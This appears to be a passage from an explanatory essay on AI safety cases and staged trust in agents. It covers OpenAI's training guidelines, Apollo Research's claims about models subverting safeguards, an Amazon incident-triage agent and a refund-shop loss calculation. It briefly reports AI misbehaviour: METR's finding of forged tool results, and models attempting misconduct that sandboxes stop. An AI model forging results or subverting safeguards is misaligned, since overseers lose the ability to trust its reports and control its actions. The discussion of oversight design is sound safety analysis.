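AI researchers took up safety cases before developers had much practice with them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

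Under the guidelines, a run should pause automatically if no one acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. But an automatic pause wouldn't have reversed the no-change verdict of 27 June, because OpenAI's responders had already looked into that alert.

The guidelines would also give a veto over each run to several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Vetoes reduce the miss rate only if the managers notice different problems, which is less likely when they all read the same document. Zvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

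OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This protects saved evidence, but it wouldn't by itself prevent the forged tool results that METR found, because a result can already be false when the system stores it.

The guidelines call for dissenting views, or "pre-mortems", in which people explain in advance how a run could go wrong. These serve the same purpose as the rival explanation in the refund report. The guidelines also call for a complete account of the remaining risks, but Zvi worries about relying on a list. Like seeded faults, a list covers only what somebody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because if only successful misconduct were recorded, a model would look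 better whenever its sandbox worked. He thinks the guidelines are well worth following but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

The September guidelines covered only training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release.

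Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to do so.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
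- The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. Apollo also promises to list the questions it couldn't assess and to explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Few reports that conclude nothing needs to change include either. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

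### Trust in stages

Owners can limit possible losses by restricting what an agent is allowed to do, then relax the restrictions as evidence accumulates. OpenAI did something similar with a model trained for long tasks. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use by employees revealed failures that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and then restored limited access.

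*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a more everyday example, an agent that investigates alarms about the service for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. This is the vendor's account of an agent that runs on the product it sells, so its successes need independent confirmation. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes later. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

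The agent has read-only access to the cloud accounts it investigates, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. The team can require approval for the other calls. Every claim the agent posts links to the query behind it, so an engineer can check the evidence without accepting the diagnosis. When a judgement is unclear, models from three companies answer separately, and the team treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. After unfamiliar incidents, the agent also drafts new instructions, which engineers review.

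These restrictions limit the damage the agent can do directly, but not the harm from a wrong diagnosis. If it dismisses a real outage as a false alarm, the engineer may go back to bed. Somarouthu reports hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs, but this doesn't give a miss rate, because the corrections cover only errors that somebody noticed. Corrections can also do harm, because the system passes each one to every future session. Somarouthu admits that the program for collecting lessons once accepted whatever text was pending.

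The Princeton researchers suggest that moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews an agent's output, but that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures is unacceptable when the agent acts alone. They also recommend repeating tests regularly, in case performance declines without anyone noticing.

The refund shop could start by letting the agent prepare refunds for a person to approve. Later, it could let the agent pay small refunds itself, up to a daily limit, with a person checking each week's payments against the full policy. If the limit is $500 a day and the weekly check catches any fault, the shop can lose at most $3,500 before the fault is caught. With the weak reviewer's 22% chance of a fault, the expected loss is $770, which still justifies a $500 audit. If the limit is $300 a day, the expected loss falls to $462, and the shop can accept the same reviewer's verdict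 without an audit.

The owner can raise the limit when the reviewer catches more seeded faults, but not just because of a long run of quiet weeks. If someone changes the model or the harness, the limit should go back down until the reviewer passes a new test.
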